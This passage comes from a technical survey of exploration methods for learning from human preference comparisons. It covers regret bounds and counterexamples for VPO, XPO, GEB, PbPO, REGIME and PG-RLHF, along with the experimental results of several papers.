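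For $M=1$ and $\eta=10$, that is about 11,000 rounds. Li and Yan note that InstructGPT worked best with a KL weight of about 0.01 to 0.02, which corresponds to an $\eta$ between 50 and 100. At $\eta=50$, the number of rounds already exceeds $10^{21}$.

Drawing one response in each pair from the reference policy would quickly fix this example, since $a_0$ would appear in at least about a third of the pairs. Li and Yan describe XPO and SELM as following this approach, and construct a second example against it. In this example, $a_0$ has reward 0, $a_1$ has the maximum reward $M$, and $a_2$ has reward $M-2$. The reference policy almost always produces $a_0$, and gives each of the two good responses only a small probability $q$.

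Both good responses beat $a_0$ nearly every time. After a run of such wins, the fitted reward is at its upper limit for both, and the learner treats them as equally good. A direct comparison would settle the matter easily, because $a_1$ beats $a_2$ 88% of the time, but people rarely see that pair. For $\eta\ge1$ and $q\ge e^{-\eta M}$, Li and Yan prove that with probability at least 1/64 the loss is at least 0.01 on every round from the second up to

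$$\min\big\{1/q,\ e^M/2\big\}.$$

The constants are small, but the actual loss in this example is often larger. If $q$ is well above $e^{-\eta M}$, treating the good responses as equal loses about 0.43 at $\eta=1$ and 0.93 at $\eta=10$.

GSHF draws its pairs in the same way, so the same run of wins would mislead it too. This does not contradict its guarantee, because the radius $\beta$ contains $1/\gamma$, which grows like $e^M$. Drawing pairs this way makes some exponential dependence on the reward range unavoidable, so a better proof could not remove it.

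### Comparing each policy with the one before it

Li and Yan's own algorithm draws one response from the current policy $\pi_t$ and the other from the previous policy $\pi_{t-1}$. It also replaces the fixed calibration policy with the most recent one, so the optimistic step favours responses whose lead over recent responses is uncertain, and the next comparison measures that lead. As the policy improves, new responses are compared with better ones, and people see fewer pairs with an obvious winner.

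The guarantee assumes that the reference policy is not too badly aligned with human preferences. Whenever one response is much better than another, the reference policy must give the better one at least $q$ times the probability of the worse one. "Much better" means that the exponentials of their rewards differ by a factor of at least $\tau$. The regret, measured with the KL penalty, is then at most

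$$\Big(\tau+q^{-1/\eta}\,T^{\frac{\eta+1}{2\eta+1}}\Big)\cdot\mathrm{poly}(A,M,\log T),$$

where $A$ is the number of possible responses and the degree of the polynomial does not depend on $\eta$. The reward range $M$ no longer appears in an exponent. A poor reference policy also does much less harm. With $q$ equal to one in a million and $\eta=10$, the factor $q^{-1/\eta}$ is only about 4, whereas the second example forces losses for up to a million rounds if $M$ is large enough.

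In exchange, their bound grows faster with $T$. The exponent of $T$ is 0.52 at $\eta=10$ and 0.67 at $\eta=1$, compared with 0.5 for the older algorithms. Li and Yan conjecture, but do not prove, that this faster growth is unavoidable without an exponential factor. Their bound also grows faster than the logarithmic bounds for greedy sampling and K-UCB.

Other work, including that of Faury and colleagues on logistic bandits, had already weakened the effect of the reward range. For comparisons, *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, also from 2025, replaced the exponential dependence on the reward range with a polynomial one. Li and Yan claim the first regret bound that is polynomial in all the parameters at once.

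One of those parameters is the number of responses, $A$. Li and Yan analyse a single prompt whose responses share no features, so comparing two of them gives no direct information about a third. Without a KL penalty, their bound includes a term of order $A^2M\sqrt T$, which falls below the trivial bound $MT$ only after about $A^4$ rounds. With a hundred possible responses, that is 100 million comparisons. Li and Yan leave the extension to many prompts for future work.

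## Can a language model explore without computing a confidence set?

An optimistic learner has to know how uncertain the reward of each response is, and then find the response with the highest optimistic value. Both steps are impractical for a language model. The data matrix $V$ needs fixed features, but the reward is a neural network whose features can change during training. And with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{901}$ possible responses of 200 tokens, far too many to search. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2025) therefore leaves out the confidence set and changes the loss that fits the reward. Li and Yan's first counterexample concerns this method, VPO.

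### Favouring rewards with a high achievable value

Let $J(r,\pi)$ be the value of policy $\pi$, including the KL penalty, if $r$ were the true reward. Let $J^*(r)=\max_\pi J(r,\pi)$ be the highest value that any policy could achieve under $r$. VPO fits the reward by minimising

$$\mathcal L(r)-\mu\,J^*(r),$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the negative log-likelihood of the comparisons. If two rewards explain the labels equally well, the learner prefers the one that promises more. The weight $\mu$ sets how much fit it will give up for a higher promised value. Kumar and Becker used the same idea in adaptive control in 1982.

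Reversing the sign makes the learner pessimistic. It then minimises $\mathcal L(r)+\mu J^*(r)$, so it tends to select a reward under which even the best policy has low value.

With linear rewards, we can see how this replaces the width. Near the maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$, the loss grows like half the squared distance from $\hat\theta$, measured with its matrix of second derivatives $H$. For a policy with average features $\psi$, the optimistic learner in effect uses the value

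$$\max_\theta\Big\{\langle\theta,\psi\rangle-\frac1{2\mu}\|\theta-\hat\theta\|_H^2\Big\}=\langle\hat\theta,\psi\rangle+\frac\mu2\,\|\psi\|_{H^{-1}}^2.$$

This bonus is proportional to the squared width, unlike the classical bonus, and it doesn't need to be computed. In the example with responses A, B and C, B has an estimated lead of 0.5. Setting $\mu=1$ gives it an optimistic lead of about 0.51 and a pessimistic lead of about 0.49. C has an estimated lead of 0.7, and its optimistic and pessimistic leads are about 1.26 and 0.14. The optimistic algorithm therefore still tries C, and the pessimistic one still picks B.

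### The loss in terms of the policy

Adding a constant $c$ to every reward leaves $\mathcal L$ unchanged but raises $J^*$ by $c$, so the learner could increase the bonus without limit. Cen and colleagues prevent this by requiring the reward to average zero under a fixed calibration policy $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}$.

Solving the Gibbs formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,a)=\frac1\eta\Big(\log\frac{\pi_r(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}+\log Z(x)\Big),$$

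where $Z$ is the normalising constant. The achievable value $J^*(r)$ is the average of $\tfrac1\eta\log Z(x)$ over prompts. Since $Z$ is the same for every response to a prompt, we can average the formula over the responses of any policy we like. Under $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}$ the reward averages zero, which leaves

$$J^*(r)=-\frac1\eta\,\mathbb E_{x,\,a\sim\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_r(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\Big].$$

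Substituting both expressions turns the reward-fitting problem into a loss for the policy itself. With $a_i^+$ for the preferred response and $a_i^-$ for the other, it is

$$-\sum_i\log\sigma\Big(\frac1\eta\log\frac{\pi(a_i^+\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i^+\mid x_i)}-\frac1\eta\log\frac{\pi(a_i^-\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i^-\mid x_i)}\Big)\;\pm\;\frac\mu\eta\,\mathbb E_{x,\,a\sim\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}}\big[\log\pi(a\mid x)\big].$$

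The sum is the ordinary DPO loss. The plus sign gives optimism, which lowers the probability of the calibration policy's responses, and the minus sign gives pessimism, which raises that probability.

Suppose the calibration policy always answers A. Optimistic training then pushes A's probability down, so the probability of some other response must rise. The 400 comparisons of A and B hold the ratio of their probabilities almost fixed, so B's probability falls along with A's. Four comparisons hardly constrain C, so its probability rises. The learner explores C because the DPO loss penalizes changes that contradict the labels, even though the bonus contains no information about uncertainty.

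### Guarantees for VPO and XPO

For the online version of VPO, Cen and colleagues split the loss of the current policy $\pi_t$ on each round into two parts:

$$J^*(r^*)-J(r^*,\pi_t)=\big[J^*(r^*)-J^*(r_t)\big]+\big[J(r_t,\pi_t)-J(r^*,\pi_t)\big].$$

Because $r_t$ minimises the loss with the bonus, the first bracket is at most $\big(\mathcal L(r^*)-\mathcal L(r_t)\big)/\mu$, which is very negative if $r_t$ fits the labels badly. The second bracket is how much $r_t$ overestimates the current policy. A reward that overestimates policies the learner has already tried fits the labels badly, and the elliptical potential lemma limits how often $r_t$ can be wrong about new ones. The lemma therefore bounds the regret even though the learner never computes $V$.

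If the calibration policy is the reference policy, the regret is at most of order $e^{(2+\eta)S}\sqrt{dT}$, up to logarithms, where $S$ bounds the length of $\theta$. The proof assumes a finite number of candidate rewards, and the bound omits the logarithm of that number. For linear rewards this logarithm is of order $d$, so including it, with a suitable $\mu$, makes the bound grow like $d\sqrt T$, as is usual for linear bandits.

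The exponential factor is a bigger problem, at about 163,000 when $S=1$ and $\eta=10$. It arises because the proof needs the reward gap between the current policy and the calibration policy, while people compare only responses from the current policy. Relating the two requires a density ratio that can grow exponentially with $\eta$. Li and Yan's first example relies on the same mismatch.

Xie et al.'s Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO, 2024) adds nearly the same term to the DPO loss. The term sums $\log\pi(a\mid x)$ over responses sampled from the reference policy. Each comparison pair contains one such response and one from the current policy, so the labels measure the gap used in the proof, and the factor $e^{\eta S}$ disappears. A factor exponential in the range of rewards remains, and Li and Yan's second example shows that it cannot be avoided.

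Apart from that factor, XPO's loss after $T$ comparisons shrinks like $\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\log|\Pi|/T}$. Here $\Pi$ is the class of policies the network can represent, which must contain the best one, and

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\min_\nu\,\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\,\max_{x,a}\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\nu(a\mid x)}.$$

This coefficient, called coverability, measures how well a single distribution $\nu$ can cover every policy in the class. It doesn't depend on a dataset, and the learner doesn't need to know $\nu$. If the class had ten policies, an equal mixture of them would give a coefficient of at most 10, however rarely the reference policy produced their responses. Xie and colleagues showed that without a bonus, the number of comparisons needed can be exponential in $\eta$.

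For fixed data, Cen and colleagues prove that the policy $\hat\pi$ trained with the reversed sign also maximises

$$\min_r\Big\{J(r,\pi)+\frac1\mu\mathcal L(r)\Big\}.$$

This is pessimism with a confidence set whose size adapts to the policy. Their bound on the loss falls like $1/\sqrt n$, but it includes the squared width of the trained policy, which is certain to be small only if the data cover every direction. The usual argument for pessimism avoids this. Let $w$ be the width of a comparator $\pi$, ignoring $\lambda$. Then

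$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\le\beta w+\frac{\mu w^2}{2\gamma}+\frac{\mathcal L(\theta^*)-\mathcal L(\hat\theta)}\mu.$$

With the best $\mu$, the right-hand side is of order $\beta w$, as it is for the pessimistic learner of Zhu and colleagues. But the best $\mu$ depends on $w$, so a developer who avoids computing widths has to tune $\mu$ by trial and error.

### Can the bonus favour familiar responses?

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that the theory behind these bonuses does not deliver optimism. They define optimism without measuring uncertainty. A bonus $B$ is optimistic if

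$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\pi_s(a\mid x)}\left(\frac{\partial B}{\partial\pi(a\mid x)}\right)<0,$$

where $\pi_s$ is the mixture of all policies that have produced data so far. The inner derivative is the push that the bonus gives to a response's probability. The condition requires a stronger push for responses that the learner has rarely sampled. In their analysis they use the reference policy $\pi_0$ in place of $\pi_s$.

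Their first result concerns the KL penalty. They write the reward as $\tfrac1\eta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$, as DPO does, and substitute it into the achievable value:

$$J^*(r)=\frac1\eta\,\mathbb E_x\log\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_0}\big[e^{\eta r(x,a)}\big]=\frac1\eta\,\mathbb E_x\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)=0.$$

The bonus is zero for every policy, so the learner trains exactly as it would with plain DPO.

They then replace KL with α-divergences, a family of penalties that includes the usual KL penalty at $\alpha=1$, the Hellinger distance at $\alpha=1/2$ and KL with its arguments swapped at $\alpha=0$. With $u=\pi/\pi_0$, the same substitution gives

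$$B=\frac1\eta\,\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\Big[\frac{u^\alpha-1}\alpha\Big],\qquad\frac{\partial B}{\partial\pi(a\mid x)}=\frac1\eta\Big(\frac{\pi_0(a\mid x)}{\pi(a\mid x)}\Big)^{1-\alpha}.$$

For $\alpha<1$ the push is stronger for responses that the reference policy already prefers, and the bonus is largest when $\pi=\pi_0$.

For example, suppose a prompt has two responses. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the current policy gives each 0.5. The table shows the push on each response, without the common factor $1/\eta$. Only the difference between the two pushes matters, because the probabilities must sum to one.

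| Bonus | Push on the common response | Push on the rare response | Which gains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievable value, KL | 1.00 | 1.00 | neither |
| Achievable value, Hellinger | 1.34 | 0.45 | common |
| VPO with $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}=\pi_0$, KL | −1.80 | −0.20 | rare |
| Same calibration, Hellinger | −1.07 | 0.36 | rare |
| Corrected bonus with $u=1+\alpha-\pi$, either penalty | −0.90 | −0.10 | rare |

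The third and fourth rows show that the failure depends on the choice of constant in the reward. Writing the reward as $\tfrac1\eta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ makes the achievable value zero for every policy, so a bonus for achievable value has no effect. VPO instead sets the average reward under $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}$ to zero. If $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}=\pi_0$, staying at the reference policy has value zero, so the achievable value is never negative and is zero only if the reference policy is already optimal. The bonus therefore favours moving away from $\pi_0$. This argument holds for any divergence penalty.

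Li and colleagues accept that the implemented losses of VPO, XPO and SELM are effective, and they attribute this to adaptations that work only for KL. They also object that VPO in practice uses rejected responses in place of samples from $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}$, and that the reward need not average zero over those responses. Cen and colleagues had already answered part of this objection in the published VPO paper, where they remark that any other constant could replace the zero. But their theorem also requires a calibration policy that is fixed in advance, and rejected responses don't meet this requirement because which responses are rejected depends on the labels.

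Li and colleagues propose a correction, the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB), which keeps the formula for $B$ but replaces the ratio $u$ with a function that falls as $\pi$ rises. Their three choices are $1+\alpha-\pi$, $1/\pi$ and $\operatorname{arctanh}(1-\pi)+\alpha$. Under KL, the bonus becomes the average of $u$ over the reference policy's responses. Choosing $u=1-\log\pi$ gives the bonus of XPO and SELM, so GEB includes the losses of these earlier methods.

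With $\pi_0$ in place of $\pi_s$, the definition equates being rare under the reference policy with being uncertain. In the two-response example, the corrected bonus favours the rare response equally strongly whether people have compared it a thousand times or never seen it. As with VPO, only the DPO loss differs between these cases.

### Separating exploration from other causes of improvement

A method with an exploration bonus may improve a language model because training includes more rounds of fresh responses from the current policy. The bonus may also help as a term in the loss, even if the comparisons stay the same. To isolate the effect of exploration, one would collect the same number of comparisons with and without the bonus, then train a separate model on each set using the same loss.

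Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) simulated one prompt with ten responses in the first version of *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO). With a well-chosen $\mu$, the bonus reduced total regret in the long run but slightly increased it over the first 100 rounds, as expected from exploration.

The language-model experiment trained a small PaLM 2 model to summarise Reddit posts, with a larger PaLM 2 model as the annotator. At both $\mu=0.01$ and $\mu=0.1$, optimistic VPO won 45% of comparisons against online DPO, lost 41% and tied the rest. Online DPO also learns from fresh responses, so extra on-policy data probably doesn't explain the advantage, but the advantage is small and the paper gives no error bars.

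The published version adds a test on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of a stronger model. Cen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model with one round of DPO and three of VPO, using labels from another model. Its length-controlled win rate rose by 14.5 points to 22.5%. That gain combines the effects of DPO, fresh data and the bonus. They also took the DPO results for comparison from the SELM paper rather than from their own runs.

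Li and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. All methods used the same prompts and the same three-round loop, with a reward model as annotator, and differed only in the loss. The table shows percentage win rates against the starting model under the KL penalty.

| Method | Mistral, one run | Mistral, mean of five | Llama 3, one run | Llama 3, mean of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.4 | 77.5 | 73.1 | 72.9 |
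| SELM | 77.6 | – | 74.2 | – |
| XPO | 79.7 | – | 72.4 | – |
| VPO | 78.6 | – | 71.6 | – |
| GEB, $1+\alpha-\pi$ | 81.0 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 73.9 |
| GEB, $1/\pi$ | 80.0 | 79.7 | 74.8 | 74.4 |
| GEB, arctanh | 79.7 | 79.6 | 75.0 | 74.6 |

The three older bonuses beat DPO in only three of six cases. GEB beat it in all six, by 1 to 3 points on average over five runs, with standard deviations of about 1. Across all three penalties, 13 of the 18 comparisons between GEB and its counterpart without a bonus had a p-value below 0.05. Li and colleagues tried five weights for the bonus and kept the one that performed best, which favours GEB somewhat because plain DPO has no such weight to tune. As their proofs predict, the uncorrected bonus matched DPO exactly under KL, and under the Hellinger penalty it did worse than no bonus on both models.

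However, the gain from GEB may not come from exploration. Li and colleagues apply the bonus only to rejected responses, so it lowers the probability of responses that lost, as DPO already does. When they applied it to all responses on Mistral, win rates fell to 79.6–79.8% under KL and 72.3–73.4% under the Hellinger penalty. The Hellinger win rate without a bonus was 72.7%. GEB's responses were less likely under the reference policy than DPO's but hardly more varied, with about 27% of two-word sequences distinct in each case.

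The gains were larger on mathematics problems that the starting model rarely solved. Li and colleagues removed every training problem that Qwen2.5-7B solved in either of two attempts, which left about 12,000. The share of test problems with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts rose from 58% with DPO to 65–66% on OlympiadBench, and from 23% to 28–29% on the 2025 AIME competition. Exploration should matter most when good answers are rare, so these results fit their explanation better than the main results do. They do not report repeated runs for this test.

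### A separate policy for exploring

*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026) proposes Preference-Based Policy Optimization (PbPO), which trains one policy to explore and another to perform well, rather than adding an optimistic bonus to the loss. The exploring policy maximises the width of its average feature difference from the previous main policy, and people compare one response from each. The main policy is pessimistic and maximises its lead over the previous main policy under the least favourable reward in a likelihood-ratio confidence set. In practice, Jia replaces the set with a weight on the likelihood, much as VPO does but with the opposite sign.

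PbPO therefore still needs the data matrix. The reward model is a linear layer on top of a frozen language model, so the features stay fixed and the matrix is easy to update. Jia proves a regret bound of order $d\sqrt K/\gamma$ over $K$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors. The best policy's width is at most the exploring policy's, which is the largest of any policy, and the potential lemma bounds the sum of the exploring policy's widths over the rounds. The regret counts only the main policy, so poor responses from the exploring policy don't add to it, though people still have to read them.

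Jia trained 7-billion-parameter models for 300 rounds of 32 comparisons each, labelled by GPT-4. The table shows average accuracy on five tests of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics, over three random seeds.

| Method | LLaMA 2 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 48.4 | 63.6 |
| DPO on fixed data | 49.7 | 65.9 |
| Online DPO, 300 rounds | 50.8 | 67.2 |
| Online PPO, 300 rounds | 49.9 | 67.6 |
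| PbPO, 100 rounds | 52.7 | 69.0 |
| PbPO, 300 rounds | 57.1 | 71.8 |

PbPO did better after 100 rounds than the online baselines did after 300, so the number of rounds does not explain its lead. A version that scores each token did slightly better, with 57.6 and 72.4. The gains are surprisingly large for 9,600 comparisons. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, PbPO raised LLaMA 2's score from 48.3 to 57.1, while online DPO raised it to 52.3.

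One of Jia's ablations comes close to isolating exploration. It keeps the pessimistic training but draws both responses from the previous main policy instead of using the exploring policy. The resulting LLaMA 2 models levelled off at lower accuracy, which suggests that exploration helped. Accuracy fell considerably more when the exploring policy was kept and the pessimistic step was replaced with ordinary reward fitting and policy training.

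## How do reward errors become value errors over many steps?

The guarantees so far treat a response as one choice with one reward. In games, robotics and long conversations, a policy makes many choices in a row, and early choices affect which situations it meets later. People then compare whole sequences, and the learner has to work out what those comparisons imply about each step.

### Comparing whole trajectories

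A trajectory $\tau$ is a sequence of states and actions $s_1,a_1,\dots,s_H,a_H$, where the horizon $H$ is the number of steps. Zhu and colleagues assume that each step has a reward $\langle\theta^*,\phi(s,a)\rangle$ and that people compare two trajectories from the same starting state by their total rewards. With $\phi(\tau)=\sum_h\phi(s_h,a_h)$ for the summed features, the $i$-th comparison contributes

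$$u_i=\phi(\tau_i)-\phi(\tau_i'),\qquad V=\lambda I+\sum_{i=1}^n u_iu_i^\top.$$

The confidence ellipsoid is derived as before, except that $M$ is now the largest possible difference in reward between two whole trajectories. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, then $M=H$, and $1/\gamma$ grows from about 5 for one step to 485 million for twenty. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1 however long the trajectory is, the horizon has no effect on $\gamma$. A difference of 20 is implausible for human annotators, because it implies that they prefer the worst trajectory to the best only about twice in a billion comparisons.

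(The main text of Zhu and colleagues leaves the growing exponential out of the formula for $\gamma$, so the printed value is above 1/3 at every horizon. The slope of the logistic function never exceeds 1/4. The proof in their appendix has the correct formula.)

A label on a whole trajectory also doesn't show which step earned it. Suppose a trajectory can have two features, a good opening and a good ending, and people make 100 comparisons between trajectories with both and trajectories with neither. With $\lambda=1$, a trajectory with both has a width of 0.10, but one with only the good opening has a width of 0.71, because the labels determine only the sum of the two features' weights.

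To get from rewards to values, let $\psi(\pi)$ be the average of $\phi(\tau)$ over the trajectories of a policy $\pi$. Its value is $J(\pi)=\langle\theta^*,\psi(\pi)\rangle$, so the error in the estimated difference between two policies is at most

$$\beta\,\|\psi(\pi)-\psi(\pi')\|_{V^{-1}}.$$

If the learner knows how actions change the state, it can compute $\psi(\pi)$ and treat each policy as a single response with those features. Zhu and colleagues' guarantee for pessimism then applies to policies.

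People can also compare two actions in the same state by the total reward that would follow if every later action were optimal. These comparisons give a confidence set for the value of acting optimally from then on. If they cover all directions well, the greedy policy is good. If coverage is poor, pessimism is hard to apply because it needs a lower bound on the value of every candidate policy, and the comparisons provide information only about the optimal one.

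### Exploring before anyone labels

An algorithm called REGIME picks all its comparisons before anyone gives a label. Assume first that it knows the transitions, the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action. Starting from $V_1=\lambda I$, on round $n$ it finds the two policies whose average features differ most under the current matrix,

$$(\pi_n,\pi_n')=\arg\max_{\pi,\pi'}\|\psi(\pi)-\psi(\pi')\|_{V_n^{-1}},$$

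adds the outer product of $\psi(\pi_n)-\psi(\pi_n')$ to the matrix, and records one trajectory from each policy. After $N$ rounds people compare the recorded pairs. The learner fits $\hat\theta$ and returns the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest estimated value.

This is a greedy learner, so its loss is at most $\beta\,\|\psi(\pi^*)-\psi(\hat\pi)\|_{V_{N+1}^{-1}}$. Let $w_n$ be the width of the pair chosen on round $n$. No pair of policies was wider on that round, and widths only shrink as the matrix grows, so the final width of the pair $(\pi^*,\hat\pi)$ is at most every $w_n$. It is therefore no larger than their average, and

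$$\|\psi(\pi^*)-\psi(\hat\pi)\|_{V_{N+1}^{-1}}\le\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^Nw_n\le\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^Nw_n^2}\le\sqrt{\frac{2d}N\log\Big(1+\frac Nd\Big)}.$$

The last step uses the elliptical potential lemma, assuming $\lambda$ is at least the squared length of the longest feature difference. With 20 features, the bound is 0.16 after 10,000 comparisons and 0.02 after a million. If every time step has its own reward weights, $Hd$ replaces $d$.

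The matrix contains average features, while people judge two particular trajectories. The sampled feature difference $u$ has mean $\psi(\pi_n)-\psi(\pi_n')$, and the average of $uu^\top$ equals the outer product of that mean plus a covariance. Sampled trajectories are therefore, on average, at least as informative as the average features. They may be less informative in a given run, so a concentration bound adds a term to the squared radius that grows only like $\log N$.

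The learner needs no pessimism because the design covers every policy in the class. The design also doesn't depend on the labels, so two groups with different preferences could label the same trajectories and each train its own policy. However, searching over all pairs of policies is infeasible for a language model. Jia's exploring policy solves an easier version of the problem, in which one of the two policies is fixed.

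### Unknown transitions

Usually the learner also has to estimate the transitions, and then it has only an approximation $\hat\psi(\pi)$ to each policy's average features. The error in a policy's value has two parts:

$$\langle\theta^*,\psi(\pi)\rangle-\langle\hat\theta,\hat\psi(\pi)\rangle=\langle\theta^*-\hat\theta,\ \hat\psi(\pi)\rangle+\langle\theta^*,\ \psi(\pi)-\hat\psi(\pi)\rangle.$$

More labels shrink the first part. The second remains even if the learner knows the reward exactly, and it builds up over the trajectory. Suppose that, under any policy, the estimated next-state probabilities at each step differ from the true ones by a total of at most $\epsilon$ on average. After one step the distribution over states is wrong by at most $\epsilon$. Each further step passes on the existing error and adds at most $\epsilon$, so by step $h$ it is wrong by at most $h\epsilon$. With step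 rewards between 0 and 1, the value error is at most

$$\sum_{h=1}^H h\,\epsilon=\frac{H(H+1)}2\,\epsilon.$$

To keep this bound below 0.1, $\epsilon$ must be at most 0.0018 for ten steps and 0.00002 for a hundred. If the total reward is at most 1, the bound grows only in proportion to $H$.

Learning the transitions takes interaction with the environment but no human judgement, so REGIME does it first and then chooses pairs using $\hat\psi$. In linear Markov decision processes, where the next-state probabilities are also linear in known features, the number of trajectories grows like $(d^5+d^2/\gamma^2)/\varepsilon^2$ for a target loss $\varepsilon$, and the number of labels like $d^2/(\gamma^2\varepsilon^2)$. With ten features, $d^5$ is 100,000. If $1/\gamma$ is 5, the label term is 2,500, so people see only a small share of the trajectories. If $1/\gamma$ is 150, it is over two million,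 and nearly all the trajectories need labels. (These figures leave out constants, logarithms and powers of $H$.)

Text generation doesn't have this second source of error. If each token is an action and the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the next state is just the old one with the token appended. The learner still has to estimate $\psi(\pi)$ by sampling prompts and responses, but it doesn't have to explore an unknown environment to do so. The transition problem returns once a user replies or the model calls a tool, because the next state then depends on something outside the model.

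### Policy covers and a baseline for every comparison

*Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* handles unknown transitions without estimating them. Its algorithm, PG-RLHF, improves the policy with policy gradients computed from sampled trajectories. Policy-gradient methods learn only about states that their policy reaches, so they can miss a reward that takes several correct decisions to find. PG-RLHF therefore builds on PC-PG, a 2020 algorithm by Agarwal and colleagues for known rewards. PC-PG keeps a policy cover, a mixture of all the policies trained so far, and starts each round of training from states that this mixture visits.

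PG-RLHF runs $N$ phases, each with four steps:

1. Sample states and actions from the latest policy, and add their features to a coverage matrix. This needs no labels.
2. Ask people for $m$ comparisons. One trajectory starts from a state in an earlier cover and follows the policy trained from that cover. The other comes from a fixed baseline policy.
3. Fit the reward by maximum likelihood.
4. Train the next policy for $T$ iterations on the estimated reward plus a bonus. The bonus equals the largest possible total reward for any action whose width under the coverage matrix exceeds a threshold, and is zero otherwise.

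The reward error in step 4 depends on the width of $\phi(\tau)$ for trajectories of the new policy. Adding up the widths of the individual steps gives a bound, but it can be very loose. In the example with an opening and an ending, each step has a width of 0.71, for a total of 1.42, while the whole trajectory has a width of 0.10. PG-RLHF's analysis therefore applies the potential lemma to whole trajectories.

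This runs into a mismatch. The lemma bounds the widths of vectors that enter the matrix, and the matrix contains differences $\phi(\tau)-\phi(\tau')$ from baseline trajectories $\tau'$, not $\phi(\tau)$ itself. The proof splits the two apart:

$$\|\phi(\tau)\|^2_{V_n^{-1}}\le2\,\|\phi(\tau)-\phi(\tau')\|^2_{V_n^{-1}}+2\,\|\phi(\tau')\|^2_{V_n^{-1}}.$$

Here $V_n$ is $\lambda I$ plus the average outer product of the differences in each earlier phase. The lemma takes care of the first term. For the second, the paper assumes that comparisons with the baseline say something about every direction in which the baseline has features:

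$$\mathbb E\big[(\phi(\tau)-\phi(\tau'))(\phi(\tau)-\phi(\tau'))^\top\big]\succeq c\;\mathbb E\big[\phi(\tau')\phi(\tau')^\top\big]$$

for some $c$ between 0 and 1. (The symbol $\succeq$ means that the left side is at least as large in every direction.) After $n$ phases, the matrix is then at least $cn$ times the baseline's own second-moment matrix, so the baseline's average squared width is at most $d/(cn)$. Summing $1/n$ over the phases gives a logarithm, and in total

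$$\sum_n\mathbb E\,\|\phi(\tau_n)\|^2_{V_n^{-1}}\le4d\log\Big(1+\frac Nd\Big)+\frac{4d}c\log N.$$

The assumption rules out features that cancel in every comparison, so it fails for every $c>0$ if all trajectories have the same length and one feature is constant. PG-RLHF partly avoids this by ending trajectories at random, since a constant reward per step then favours longer trajectories. But the paper states the assumption for every starting point, and in that form it fails even in the paper's own test environment, because any two trajectories from the initial state each visit that state exactly once and the visits cancel. This example does not invalidate the proof, which needs the assumption only on average over starting points in the cover, most of which are other states.

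### How many comparisons does PG-RLHF need?

The part of the loss that comes from reward error falls only like $m^{-1/4}$, where $m$ is the number of comparisons per phase. This slow rate comes from step 4, where the algorithm fits a linear function to estimated future rewards by least squares. In the proof, an error of size $e$ in the targets changes the squared loss by order $e$, which leads to a bound of order $\sqrt e$ on the change in the fitted values. After balancing this term against the others in the theorem, $m$ has to grow like $1/\varepsilon^6$ to reach a loss of $\varepsilon$, so halving the loss takes 64 times as many comparisons per phase.

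That step can be tightened. Both fits are projections onto the same convex set of functions, and such a projection never moves two points further apart, so the fitted values differ by no more than the targets do. This restores the usual $m^{-1/2}$ and lowers the requirement to about $1/\varepsilon^3$.

The paper's case for the efficiency of human feedback rests on a ratio. People answer $m$ questions per phase, after which the reward stays fixed while the algorithm runs $T$ iterations of policy training, each with about as many samples as there were questions. The share of samples that need a label is therefore about $1/T$. In the experiment there were 30 phases with 2,500 comparisons each, and the published settings imply these totals:

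| Training iterations per phase | Trajectories | Comparisons | Comparisons per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.7 million | 75,000 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 15.2 million | 75,000 | 0.5% |
| 200 | 30.2 million | 75,000 | 0.25% |

The paper connects this to Christiano et al. (2017), where human feedback on less than 1% of an agent's interactions was enough for complex tasks. I think the ratio explains less than it seems to. It decreases down the table only because the algorithm simulates more trajectories, while people answer the same number of questions in every row. With 22 states and 5 actions, the environment has 110 reward weights, so 75,000 comparisons come to nearly 700 per weight.

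The task requires exploration because the agent must take five correct actions in a row to get a reward of 1. A random policy does this in about one of 3,800 attempts, even if no trajectory stops early. Over 50 runs, PG-RLHF performed almost as well as PC-PG, which observed the true rewards. So with the number of comparisons used here, learning the reward from them reduced performance only slightly.

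The theorem gives almost no information about this experiment because of the curvature constant $\gamma$. Trajectories stop with probability 0.1 at each step, and the longest of 150,000 would typically have about 120 steps. With step rewards between 0 and 1, the theorem has to allow for total rewards of up to about 120, which makes $1/\gamma$ roughly $10^{52}$. In this environment, no trajectory can earn more than 1 in total, and $1/\gamma$ is about 5.

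If the features can't represent the value function, there is another error that more data doesn't reduce. It depends on how poorly the best linear fit approximates the value function on states the optimal policy visits. The paper's version for two-layer neural networks has a further error term that falls like the network's width to the power $-1/16$, so halving that term takes a network about 65,000 times as wide.

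### Rewards that depend on a hidden state

The learner often can't observe everything the reward depends on, although the analysis so far assumes it can. For example, a reader who gets lost halfway through a long explanation gets little from the rest, however good it is, and the transcript doesn't record when that happened. The reward of a step then depends on the reader's hidden state as well as on the text.

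One could treat the whole history as the state. A language model's features can in principle do this, since they take in all the text so far. If the text fully determines the hidden state, the features only need to be rich enough to express it. But without structure, there are too many histories to learn about each one separately. With five options per step, there are almost ten million histories after ten steps.

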